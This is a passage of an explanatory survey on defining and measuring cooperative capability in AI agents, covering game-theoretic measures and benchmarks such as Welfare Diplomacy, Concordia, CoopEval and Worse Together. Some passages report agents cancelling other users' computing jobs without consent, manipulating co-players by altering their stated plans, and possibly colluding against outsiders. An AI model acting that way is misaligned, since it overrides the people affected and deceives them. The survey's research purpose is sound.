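individual advantage = (payoff − reference payoff) / (best possible payoff − reference payoff)

The mutual advantage of an outcome is the smallest individual advantage that any player gets from it. The players should choose the outcome with the most mutual advantage, provided that everyone gets at least their maximin payoff.

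With the disagreement point as the reference, option A gives the first player 100% of its best possible gain and the second 33%, so the mutual advantage is 33%. Option B gives them 40% and 100%, so the mutual advantage is 40% and B ranks first. Tripling a player's payoffs triples both the numerator and the denominator of its fraction, so the result stays the same. In the earlier game of Chicken, with a crash as the reference, the mutual advantage is 67% when both drivers swerve and 33% when only one does. Unlike the sum of payoffs, it is therefore lower when one driver locks the wheel and the other swerves than when both swerve.

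The measure still compares the players in one respect, because it treats 40% of one player's possible gain as equal to 40% of another's. The game theorist Ken Binmore objects to such rules with an example in which Eve is so jaded that she finds the best option only slightly less dull than the worst, while Adam finds the difference enormous. Treating the two ranges as equal seems unfair to Adam. Karpus and Radzvilas, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, reply that this objection assumes we can compare how well off Adam and Eve are. They say they designed the measure for cases where we can't, and that where we can, they would rescale the advantages first.

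That answer is consistent, but the measure also depends on the reference payoffs. Karpus and Radzvilas discuss a game in which one outcome gives the players 9 and 10 and another gives them 10 and 1. If both reference payoffs are 0, the measure clearly ranks (9, 10) higher. But the first player can guarantee itself 9, so if the references are the maximin payoffs, it gains nothing from (9, 10). The measure then ranks (10, 1) higher, although that outcome gives the first player only 1 more and the second player 9 less.

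The ranking also depends on the best possible payoffs. Suppose we add a third option, which gives the first player 20 and the second nothing. Its mutual advantage is 0, so the rule will never select it. But adding it lowers the first player's individual advantage to 25% in A and 10% in B, so A now ranks above B. A developer could therefore change an agent's score by adding an option to the test that no competent agent would take.

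### Improvements that need no agreement about fairness

The measures so far all try to identify the best agreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) examines whether players can improve their situation without doing so. In its main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each sends a representative to decide whether to demand it or hold back. If both demand it with armies, they fight a war. Neither country knows how its representative will play.

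The countries can make a binding agreement to send the representatives without armies and to reward them as if a clash of demands were still as bad as a war. The representatives then face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same choices, but a clash would no longer lead to war.

| Representatives' choices | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
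|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the representatives do, neither country ends up worse off than it would have been. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a *safe Pareto improvement*. It assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Nobody has to decide which country has the better claim to the desert, compare the two countries' utilities, or predict who would have backed down.

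In Chicken, by contrast, two drivers who each expect the other to give way will both reject a coin toss over who swerves, even though it looks fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, get around this by bringing in an outsider. Their version of the game gives −9 each for a crash, 5 and 1 if one driver swerves, and 3 each if both do. Instead of driving, the drivers write down their choices and pay each other so that their payoffs match the real game's. If the written choices would have led to a crash, nobody crashes, but the drivers still pay a total of 24, which leaves them with −9 each. They sell the right to receive that payment to an outside bettor in advance.

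If the bettor expects each driver to choose "straight" with probability 1/6, as in the game's equilibrium with random play, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Each driver gets half of this whatever happens and has the same incentives as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such a scheme exists for almost any game in which the total payoff can vary, as long as the bettor gives every plausible outcome some probability. They also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. In these games, letting players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did.

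Schemes with payments assume that players can transfer utility without loss at a fixed rate, which gives them a common unit that the desert example doesn't need. Related work has relaxed other requirements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the reasoning to someone who chooses which game other people will play, such as the designer of a market.

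AI developers can also build one kind of safe Pareto improvement into an agent. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob's company leaves a market. Bob can give his agent a *surrogate goal* of preventing Alice from burning $100, which the agent treats as being as important as preventing the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. Her threat is as effective as before, but Bob suffers no harm if she carries it out.

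Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested this in 101 scenarios. A simple prompt worked poorly. Further training made models respond to the substitute threat much as they had responded to the original one. So did a three-step procedure in which a model detects the substitute threat, translates it into the original, and responds to the translation without seeing the substitute. The three-step procedure had fewer side effects, changing about 1–5% of decisions in situations where money might burn for other reasons, compared with about 9% for further training. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, but the test is still useful because it measures a cooperative skill by comparing an agent's responses with each other and needs no welfare function.

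The question of fairness arises again when several safe Pareto improvements are available and each player prefers a different one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat this choice as a separate bargaining problem and find that allowing payments tends to make it harder, since players can then also argue over who pays whom. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, adds that agents may make higher demands if they expect a safe Pareto improvement to make any conflict less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that "renegotiate" to a better outcome whenever their original demands would be incompatible. DiGiovanni reports conditions under which agents would each choose to join the same scheme of this kind, but these conditions include assumptions about what agents believe and how well they can verify each other's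 programs.

### Which constraints need a standard of fair shares

The constrained-goal definition also faces these difficulties. A tester can check a floor by looking at one co-player's payoff, but someone has to set the floor. Suppose the focal agent is the first player in the choice between A and B. If the second player's floor is 0, the agent may choose A and get 5, but if the floor is 2, it has to choose B and gets 2. To choose between these floors, the tester needs a view about how much of the gain the second player should have. The payoff scale matters too, because tripling the second player's payoffs while leaving the floor at 2 raises that player's payoff from A to 3 and makes A acceptable.

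A tester can solve the problem of scale by defining the floor as an outcome instead of a number. If the floor is "no worse off than without a deal", the tester needs to know only the co-player's own preferences, and doesn't need a comparison between people or a standard of fair shares. But an agent can meet this floor and still take nearly all of the gain. The tester also has to fix the no-deal outcome before anyone makes a threat, or an agent could make that outcome worse and then present a poor deal as an improvement.

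A stronger floor could guarantee each co-player half of its best possible gain. This would exclude A and allow B whatever scale is used, but choosing half sets a standard of fair shares, and the result depends on which other options the test includes.

Restricting the test to games that require mutual gains doesn't help with A and B, because both players gain from either option. It works if the players' interests coincide. It also works in symmetric games, where swapping the players' positions changes nothing, if they can toss a coin that both can see. Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial welfare function then recommends the same fair lottery.

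A tester could instead require agents to accept any safe Pareto improvement on offer. This test needs no standard of fair shares as long as only one such improvement is available.

A ban on lying or breaking promises most completely avoids the difficulty of measuring joint benefit, because a tester can enforce it without knowing anyone's payoffs, but a ban on exploitation doesn't avoid it if exploitation means taking more than a fair share. Even two honest agents, however, can both end up with nothing if one holds out for outcome A and the other for outcome B.

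## Formal measures that separate an agent's goals from its skill

Each definition gives an agent a single score that depends on both its goals and its skill in pursuing them. Several researchers have tried to measure the two separately. If they succeed, part of the dispute may be about agents' goals rather than their skill.

### A weight on the other player's payoff

Baumann describes how cooperative a player's aims are with a number α between 0 and 1. The player tries to maximise

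own payoff + α × the other player's payoff

A player's α is the weight it gives to the other player's payoff relative to its own. A player with an α of 0 ignores the other's payoff, and one with an α of 1 maximises the sum of both payoffs. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other's by 1.5, so a player cooperates if its α is above 1/3.

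The α needed to resolve a dilemma varies between games, so 0.5 can be more than enough in one and far too little in another. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) measures this with a game's *self-interest level*, the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep and still resolve the dilemma by passing on the rest. In this Prisoner's Dilemma it is 75%. A player who keeps 75% loses 0.375 by cooperating and gets 0.375 back from the other player's extra reward, so it breaks even. Some games with many players require them to share almost everything. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) estimates the level for more complex games by training agents in them.

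Baumann wants agents to mirror their co-player's α, as a graded version of tit-for-tat. An agent has to estimate this α from the co-player's actions or from its own rewards. Suppose each player can give any amount of help x, which adds x to the other's payoff and subtracts x²/2 from the giver's. A player does best by giving exactly α, so its co-player can infer α from the help it receives. But a player with an α of 1 who unknowingly wastes half of its help delivers 0.5, the same as a competent player with an α of 0.5. An agent that mirrors the clumsy player will therefore give half as much as it should. Baumann recognises that an agent can similarly mistake cooperation for defection if it misunderstands the environment or how its co-player sees the environment.

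The weight also leaves out skill at coordinating. Two friends who both have an α of 1 can still go to different concerts in Bach or Stravinsky. Baumann treats good bargaining as a distinct skill that intelligence doesn't guarantee, and points to humanity's wars as evidence. But Baumann also assumes, without yet giving a proof, that total welfare rises with each player's α, which is true of the game with help but not of every game.

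### The price of anarchy

Suppose two colleagues split a subscription that costs 3, and a rival service would do the same job for 1. A selfish colleague will switch even if the other doesn't, because this lowers their own cost from 1.5 to 1. The other then follows. A colleague with an α of 0.5 won't switch alone, because they would save 0.5 but the other's cost would rise by 1.5, which they count as a loss of 0.75. Two such colleagues can remain stuck with the expensive service unless they agree to switch together, which doesn't require them to care more about each other.

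The *price of anarchy* measures how bad such an outcome can be. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost or, for payoffs, the highest possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. If the colleagues don't choose at random, it is 1 when they are selfish and 3 when they have an α of 0.5. The *price of stability* is the same ratio for the best equilibrium, and is 1 in both cases.

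Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, use the same weight as Baumann and prove limits on how bad equilibria can get. When n players with weight α share costs, the price of anarchy can reach n/(1 − α), which grows without limit as α approaches 1. In a large class of congestion games, where each resource costs more as more players use it, the worst-case price of anarchy rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for complete altruists. An altruist may refuse to leave a bad arrangement because leaving would hurt those who stay.

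More altruism can also lower the price of anarchy. Chen and colleagues report this for simpler congestion games in which each player chooses one resource from the same list and nobody randomises. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) describes a similar result for games with infinitely many players who each have a negligible effect. Chen and colleagues' bounds on the price of stability also fall as α rises, in both cost-sharing and congestion games, so altruists who can find the best equilibrium may do very well.

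### Four measures for agents that act for people

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates goals from skill more fully. In a *delegation game*, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome has one payoff for each agent and another for its principal. Four measures, each from 0 to 1, describe what can go right or wrong.

| | One agent | The group of agents |
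|---|---|---|
| Goals | *Individual alignment*: how similar the agent's preferences are to its principal's | *Collective alignment*: how similar the agents' preferences are to each other |
| Skill | *Individual capability*: how close the agent comes to its best response to the others | *Collective capability*: how far the agents get beyond the worst result of selfish play |

Their example has two self-driving cars, each of which can take the motorway or a beachfront road. The cars' payoffs differ from their passengers'.

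| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

To compare preferences, Sourbut and colleagues first put all payoffs on a common scale, here from −1 to 1. Car 1's payoffs become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap between the two lists is 4/3, in the third row. Individual alignment is 1 minus half of this gap, or 1/3. For car 2 it is 5/6. (Using the largest gap keeps the arithmetic simple, but some of their results need another measure of distance.)

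Collective alignment compares each car's rescaled payoffs with the two cars' average payoffs, which are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and −1. The largest gap is 2/3 for each car, so collective alignment is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If one car's preferences were stronger than the other's, its gap would count for more.

Individual capability is 0 for the worst possible response to the other agents and 1 for the best. The motorway is always a car's best choice, so a car that takes it 90% of the time has an individual capability of 0.9.

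Collective capability builds on the price of anarchy. Two perfectly rational, selfish cars both take the motorway, for a total of 6. The best possible total is 8. If the cars reliably reach 7, they are halfway between the two and have a collective capability of 0.5. In general,

collective capability = (w − w_ε) / (w* − w₀)

Here w is the welfare that the agents reliably achieve, w* is the best attainable welfare, and w₀ is the welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium. The last term, w_ε, is the welfare in the worst approximate equilibrium, where each agent responds to the others only as well as its individual capability implies. For perfectly rational cars, w_ε and w₀ are both 6. If each car has an individual capability of 0.5, both choose at random in the worst approximate equilibrium, which gives an average total welfare of 5.5. The scale then runs from 5.5 to 7.5, so good teamwork can make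 up for some individual weakness. The formula is the same whether the agents succeed through promises, conversation or social norms.

### How the measures affect principals

Two cars with perfect individual and collective capability get a total of 8 whichever one takes the beachfront road, but their passengers get a total of 10 if car 1 takes it and only 6 if car 2 does. Car 1 prefers the motorway but its passenger prefers the beach, so excellent cooperation between the cars doesn't guarantee a good result for the passengers.

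The main theorem of Sourbut and colleagues limits how far the principals' welfare can fall below its maximum:

principals' loss ≤ misalignment + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − collective capability) × (w* − w₀)] + miscalibration

The first term depends on how far each agent's preferences differ from its principal's. The square brackets contain the losses from individual mistakes and poor teamwork, and r converts the agents' units into the principals'. Miscalibration arises when agents have the right preferences on the wrong relative scales. In the earlier choice between A and B, for example, A has the higher sum for the principals, but if the second agent's payoffs are three times its principal's, agents that maximise their own sum will choose B. Perfect alignment of each agent with its principal, even with perfect individual and collective capability, therefore guarantees the principals only a Pareto-efficient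 outcome.

A separate result is that collective alignment limits the gap between the highest attainable welfare and an ideal in which everyone gets their favourite outcome at once. For the cars, the ideal total is 12, but no pair of routes gives more than 8, so better teamwork can't close the gap.

Shared goals can't replace collective capability either. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with the Traveller's Dilemma. In a common version, two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for lost luggage. Both receive the amount of the lower claim, with $2 added for whoever made it and $2 deducted for the other. Their payoffs never differ by more than $4, so they have nearly the same interests. But each always wants to claim slightly less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss approaches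 the whole amount at stake.

Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations in which they varied one measure at a time and held the other three at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to such small games being easy to coordinate in. The pattern also appeared in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theoretical limits became looser.

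In a second experiment, they tried to infer the four measures from samples of play in random games. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. If agents always play at the same level, a tester may never see the better outcomes those agents miss. This is a serious problem for applying the formula to real AI agents, whose possible outcomes are rarely known in advance.

### What happens to the dispute

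Separating goals from skill solves one problem with the welfare definition. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives a total of 2 whatever the players' motives. If both care only about themselves, the worst equilibrium gives 0, so reaching 2 demonstrates a collective capability of 1. If both have an α of 0.5, cooperating is each player's best choice. The worst equilibrium is then also the best outcome, so the formula divides by zero and the game can't measure their collective capability. That seems right, because these players need no special skill to cooperate.

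If their principals are selfish, these generous agents have an individual alignment of only 0.75, using the same distance as for the cars. But each principal gets 1, while perfectly aligned agents with no collective capability would get each of them 0. Generosity and collective capability can therefore substitute for each other. A principal may be better off with an agent that cares about the other side, provided that the other agent does too.

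The new measures don't resolve the disagreement about fair conduct. In Chicken, a driver who locks the steering wheel forces a total payoff of 2, the highest attainable, so the pair gets a collective capability of 1, the same as two drivers who sign a contract to swerve. Individual capability doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because it counts any profitable response, however ruthless. None of the four measures includes a condition like κ, so a supporter of the constrained-goal definition would have to add one.

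The formula also needs a welfare function. Sourbut and colleagues use the average payoff, but acknowledge that "welfare" may mean little for artificial agents whose payoffs merely describe their choices. They suggest starting from Pareto improvements instead. An outcome that allows no Pareto improvement typically maximises some weighted sum of payoffs, so a tester can find the weights to describe how the agents trade off their interests. But a group whose agreements always favour the same member could get a perfect score if the weights are fitted to its behaviour.

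### One agent's share

Collective capability is a property of a group, but a developer usually wants to know about one agent. Suppose some cars follow the rule that the car with the lower number plate takes the beachfront road, while others follow the rule that the higher plate does. Two cars with the same rule always reach a total of 8. If their rules differ, half the time both give way and half the time neither does, for an average total of 3. Replacing a lower-plate car with a higher-plate car therefore raises or lowers the average total by 5, depending on which rule its partner follows.

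Testing an agent with many co-players, as Smith and colleagues do, makes its score depend on the mix of co-players. If 60% of them use the lower-plate rule, a car that uses it averages a total of 6, and a car with the other rule averages 5. The difference reflects how common each rule is, not how skilled each car is. A car that can recognise and follow either rule reaches 8 every time, and this flexibility seems to be a cooperative skill of the individual. A tester can detect it only by including both kinds of partner.

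### Selfish play as the baseline

Taking individual rationality as the baseline has odd consequences in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When both players cooperate, each gets 1 but could have got 1.5 by defecting. Judged by that game alone, both are making the worst possible response and have an individual capability of 0. To estimate the two capabilities, Sourbut and colleagues assume that a tester can observe the agents acting both alone and together.

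Sourbut and colleagues reject treating a promise or a shared signal as a move in a larger game in their measure, because doing so mixes up the agents' skill with how well their interests agree. Under that approach, agents who face a true Prisoner's Dilemma have no better option than to defect, and agents with better cooperative capabilities wouldn't be in one to begin with.

Using the worst equilibrium as the baseline can also make ordinary selfish play look like teamwork. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies auctions in which language models are the bidders and each winner pays its own bid. In theory, such auctions can lose up to 36.8% of the available welfare. With one strong model and three weaker ones, the limit on the loss was 29.9%, but the actual loss was only 5.1%. If the worst equilibrium lost 29.9%, these bidders would get a collective capability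 of about 0.83 without trying to cooperate. A tester could avoid this by using the typical result of selfish play as the baseline, but would then have to predict that result.

### Separating goals and skill in language models

Researchers can also try to set agents' goals by instruction and attribute the remaining differences to skill. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to write either selfish or collective-minded strategies. They ran the strategies in groups of up to 256 and scored each group's total payoff from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best possible).

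In one game, everyone gets 2 if at least half the group contributes to preventing a disaster, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps an extra 1. A group of four gets a total of 10 if two contribute, 8 if all four do, and 3 if one does. On a scale from the lowest total (0) to the highest (1), a group in which everyone contributes therefore scores about 0.71. Groups made up entirely of collective-minded strategies contributed too much, and all three models did best when only about half the strategies were collective-minded. The players couldn't communicate, so it was hard to decide who should hold back, even when everyone wanted the group to do well.

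Models given the same instructions also got different results. In a game about sharing a natural resource, groups of 64 collective-minded strategies by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored only 0.5, while those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini scored high. Skill may not fully explain the difference. Gemini's collective-minded strategies were less cooperative than the other models' in all three games, so Gemini may have interpreted the instructions differently.

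Yadav and colleagues, who include Sourbut, get around this by automating part of the task. Their results for o3 pointed to unwillingness to share information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another model from 2025, was fairly willing to share but bad at the rest of the task. It reached 31% of the best possible result unaided, 86% when software made all the requests for information, and 26% when software answered them. Across eight models, general ability didn't predict the group's result.

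Failures can also come from how a principal controls its agent. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) separately measures how far an agent falls short of the best action overall and how far it falls short of the best action its principal could have steered it to. Only the second shortfall gives the principal a reason to misdescribe what it wants. In 60,000 random games, the first shortfall averaged 1.64 and the second 1.17. An agent can therefore score badly because its designers gave it too few options, even if it uses those options well.

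Separate scores are informative only if both tests are hard enough. Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026), in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, gave models ten civic disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter. Two Claude models got full marks when told to propose a fair compromise. The researchers also asked seven models to write for one side, first openly and then with the sharpest framing and little space for the opposition's concerns. The second request lowered their scores for preserving dissent by an average of 1.67 points on a five-point scale. These results are preliminary because the study used only ten scenarios and relied on a Claude model as the main judge. But if strong models all get full marks for capability, the test can rank them only by propensity.

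## What benchmarks of AI agents measure

Researchers who build a benchmark of cooperation have to decide what the agents should aim for and what to score, and the two can differ. Several of the benchmarks below give each agent its own goal but score the result for the whole group. A benchmark's score can therefore fit a different definition of cooperative capability from the one its designers state.

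### High welfare, easily exploited

The 2023 benchmark *Welfare Diplomacy* defines cooperative capabilities by shared goals. It adapts Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers fight over supply centres and the first to hold 18 of them wins. The adapted version has no winner and ends after a fixed number of years. Each year, every player receives points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. A country with five centres and two units gets three points. It would get five if it disarmed completely, but then its neighbours could invade.

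Each player tries to collect points for itself, but the main score is Nash welfare, here the seventh root of the product of all seven players' points per year. Taking the root puts the score on the scale of a single player's points. In a two-player version with a square root, results of 5 and 5 would score 5, while 9 and 1 would score only 3.

This score fits the welfare definition, but the researchers computed it in *self-play*, with copies of the same model in all seven seats. An agent's own payoff, averaged over the seats, therefore equals the average payoff of all players. If w were the average, W and a version of C without κ would be equal. The product differs only because it penalises unequal results, so self-play provides little evidence of what a model does when its user's interests conflict with everyone else's.

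GPT-4 scored highest on welfare. Both it and Claude 2.0 did better than players who chose their moves at random, but many of the other models didn't. All of these models are now very old, and the researchers ran only five games for each.

They also proved, for a simplified version of the game, that all players can disarm early in a Nash equilibrium if the others jointly retaliate against anyone who breaks the peace. Disarming earlier gives everyone more points but takes better coordination, because the others may have to rearm and punish a cheat together. Cooperating well in this game therefore requires being able to punish as well as disarm.

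To test whether the models could resist exploitation, the researchers built an exploiter. It plays like GPT-4 until the others have largely disarmed or three years have passed, then attacks using a program trained on standard Diplomacy, and later disarms again to collect points. A single exploiter could profit at the other players' expense. The models failed to defend their centres and kept disarming beside openly aggressive neighbours. They continued to attribute peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it had turned hostile.

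The benchmark's second score, exploitability, measures how much the exploiter gains:

exploitability = exploiter's payoff against copies of the agent − payoff in the same seat when every player is a copy of the agent

The earlier ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows what this adds. Summed welfare ranked always-cooperate above tit-for-tat in that game. Here, the exploiter uses the best possible strategy against each agent.

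| Agent | Payoff in self-play | Best exploiter's payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three strategies, only tit-for-tat both does well against copies of itself and is hard to exploit. Measuring exploitability alone isn't enough, though, because always-defect gets a perfect score on it.

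Exploitability also measures the exploiter's gain and not the victim's loss. The exploiter gains 5 against always-cooperate, but its victim's payoff falls from 10 to −5, a loss of 15. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, exploitability even fell when two exploiters took part. Together they conquered more of the map but had to share it, and the score counts only the less successful exploiter's gain. A user who wants to know whether an agent can protect their interests would learn more from the agent's own losses.

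### Residents and visitors

Self-play also doesn't test how agents behave with strangers. Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents that learn by trial and error in simple simulated worlds, mixes the tested agents with co-players they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 250 such test scenarios. A scenario is in *resident mode* if the tested agents outnumber the unfamiliar co-players, and in *visitor mode* if the co-players outnumber them.

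The main Melting Pot score is the average reward of the tested agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the tests, also reported this measure. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a later contest rescaled it so that agents scored above 1 if they beat the best baseline. Agapiou and colleagues decided against using the total reward of all players because it is always zero in games of pure conflict. They suggest measuring the co-players' reward separately, as a sign of how an agent might affect people. Because the main score counts only the tested agents' reward, it fits the constrained-goal definition without κ.

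Whether this score rewards cooperation depends on the mode. Suppose five players each play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other four, and all unfamiliar co-players always cooperate. Four of the five players are copies of the tested agent in resident mode, and only one is in visitor mode. The tested agents' average payoffs are as follows.

| Tested agent | Resident mode | Visitor mode |
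|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| Always defects | 1.5 | 6 |

Defecting hurts in resident mode because most of the victims are copies of the defector, but it helps in visitor mode because none of them are.

The Concordia contest, held in 2024 and reported in 2025, applied the same design to language models. Smith and colleagues used resident mode to test whether a group keeps cooperating when uncooperative newcomers join, and visitor mode to test whether an agent can recognise and adopt a majority's customs. They avoided the problem in the table by mostly choosing games and co-players that keep an agent from benefiting from selfishness. The five kinds of situation were haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike, forming an alliance between two villages, and playing small games on a reality show.

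Although Smith and colleagues define cooperative intelligence in terms of mutual gains, their formal protocol scores the agent by the share of all players who act cooperatively. This avoids comparing different players' welfare, but the score matches neither W nor C because it ignores how much anyone gains. In a visitor scenario with four cooperative co-players, an agent could refuse to cooperate and still score 80%. Persuading one stubborn co-player to cooperate would raise the score as much as the agent's own cooperation.

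The contest itself used a different score. According to an appendix, the final ranking depended on each agent's own returns, which a language model assigned after reading how events had turned out. The organisers considered this a fair measure of cooperation because an agent had to cooperate skilfully to do well for itself. This was therefore a constrained-goal score, with κ built into the choice of games.

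That kind of κ doesn't rule out manipulation. One team described an agent that selectively echoed and altered other agents' stated plans to confuse them. The organisers also deliberately included some uncooperative co-players to test whether agents could adapt to them.

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All teams had to build on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and none knew the final scenarios in advance. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them.

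These numbers are weak evidence about current models. Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, and several participants reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios.

The rankings are more informative, because they changed depending on which agents took part. The organisers rated agents with Elo, a system from chess based on wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. The agent with the highest rating against the general field came last in a final among the top five and the baseline, although three other ranking methods placed it fourth of the six. The winner of the final had ranked fourth against the general field. Its designer wanted it to look for common ground with the others while still considering its own expected profit, which is close to the constrained-goal definition. Some participants complained that Elo didn't always match their intuitive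 idea of cooperation. Their complaint is understandable, since an agent can raise its Elo rating by getting more than the others do.

### Playing for one's own points

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tell each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. They then change the rules so that cooperating can be in a selfish player's interest.

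In one version, the same players meet repeatedly. In another, they change partners but can see how a new partner behaved before. In two others, players can delegate their choice to a mediator whose plan they know in advance, or sign a contract that makes them pay each other for certain actions. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation is possible in equilibrium in each version, given enough expected future rounds and enough information about the past where these matter.

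Six models played each other in every combination, making more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated the more successful models gradually replacing the others, where the version of the game allowed it. The last column shows the results.

| Version of the game | Average payoff | After selection |
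|---|---|---|
| Played once, no help | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Partners' past actions, with their earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | – |
| Partners' past actions only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models could therefore cooperate for selfish reasons, but some rules made this much easier. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts work well because they state plainly what players will lose by each action, whereas players have to interpret a long history. Tewolde also points out that "cooperation" here means benefit to the players, who might collude against outsiders.

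Each model's score is its own average payoff, which again fits the constrained-goal definition without κ. The results under contracts show why κ matters. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off averaged 1.14, more than it would get if everyone cooperated. Since no outcome in these games has a higher total than full cooperation, its co-players got less than they would have if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues remark that it was sometimes overly nice. Under a κ that forbids taking more than an equal share, Gemini might no longer rank first.

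A similar problem appears in the games without any help, where the older GPT-4o had the lowest payoff (−0.13) because it was the only model that often cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Against a constant defector, a player that cooperates half the time averages 0.5 and its co-player averages 2, for a sum of 2.5. If both players always defect, each gets 1, for a sum of 2. On these figures, GPT-4o would rank above the models that always defect under the welfare definition, but it ranks below them on its own payoff.

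### One agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave agents more practical work. In one setting, agents working for researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, agents merged software changes before a deadline, booked urgent patients into a full clinic, or arranged group meals and trips. The paper compared a team, in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other, with a single coordinator that served all the users.

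The scores measured the group's result, such as the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible value. This fits the definition of cooperative capability as maximising everyone's welfare, although each agent in a team started with only its own user's request. The results for two Claude models were as follows.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
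|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group meals and trips, one user made a particular request, such as paying more than an even share of the rent. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order often did so before reading a message about the request. In the computing setting, larger teams had trouble getting started, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

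This is useful evidence about how to build a system, but much weaker evidence about what cooperative capability is. The coordinator has nobody to cooperate with, so its advantage can't show that it is better at cooperating. Both arrangements use the same model, and its results changed a great deal when the researchers changed its instructions or the software around it. The Opus 5 team's score rose to 95.3%, above the Opus 5 coordinator's, when the researchers told the clinic's agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from other callers and book before ending a call. In the group orders, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

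In the computing setting, agents running on GPT-5.6 and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these takeovers usually had a higher group score than other runs of the same scenario. Scoring group welfare would therefore tend to reward the takeovers, whereas a rule against overriding other people's work would disqualify the agents responsible. The exact rates are uncertain because Paliskara and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge consent and didn't check its judgements against people's.

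### Cooperation by mistake

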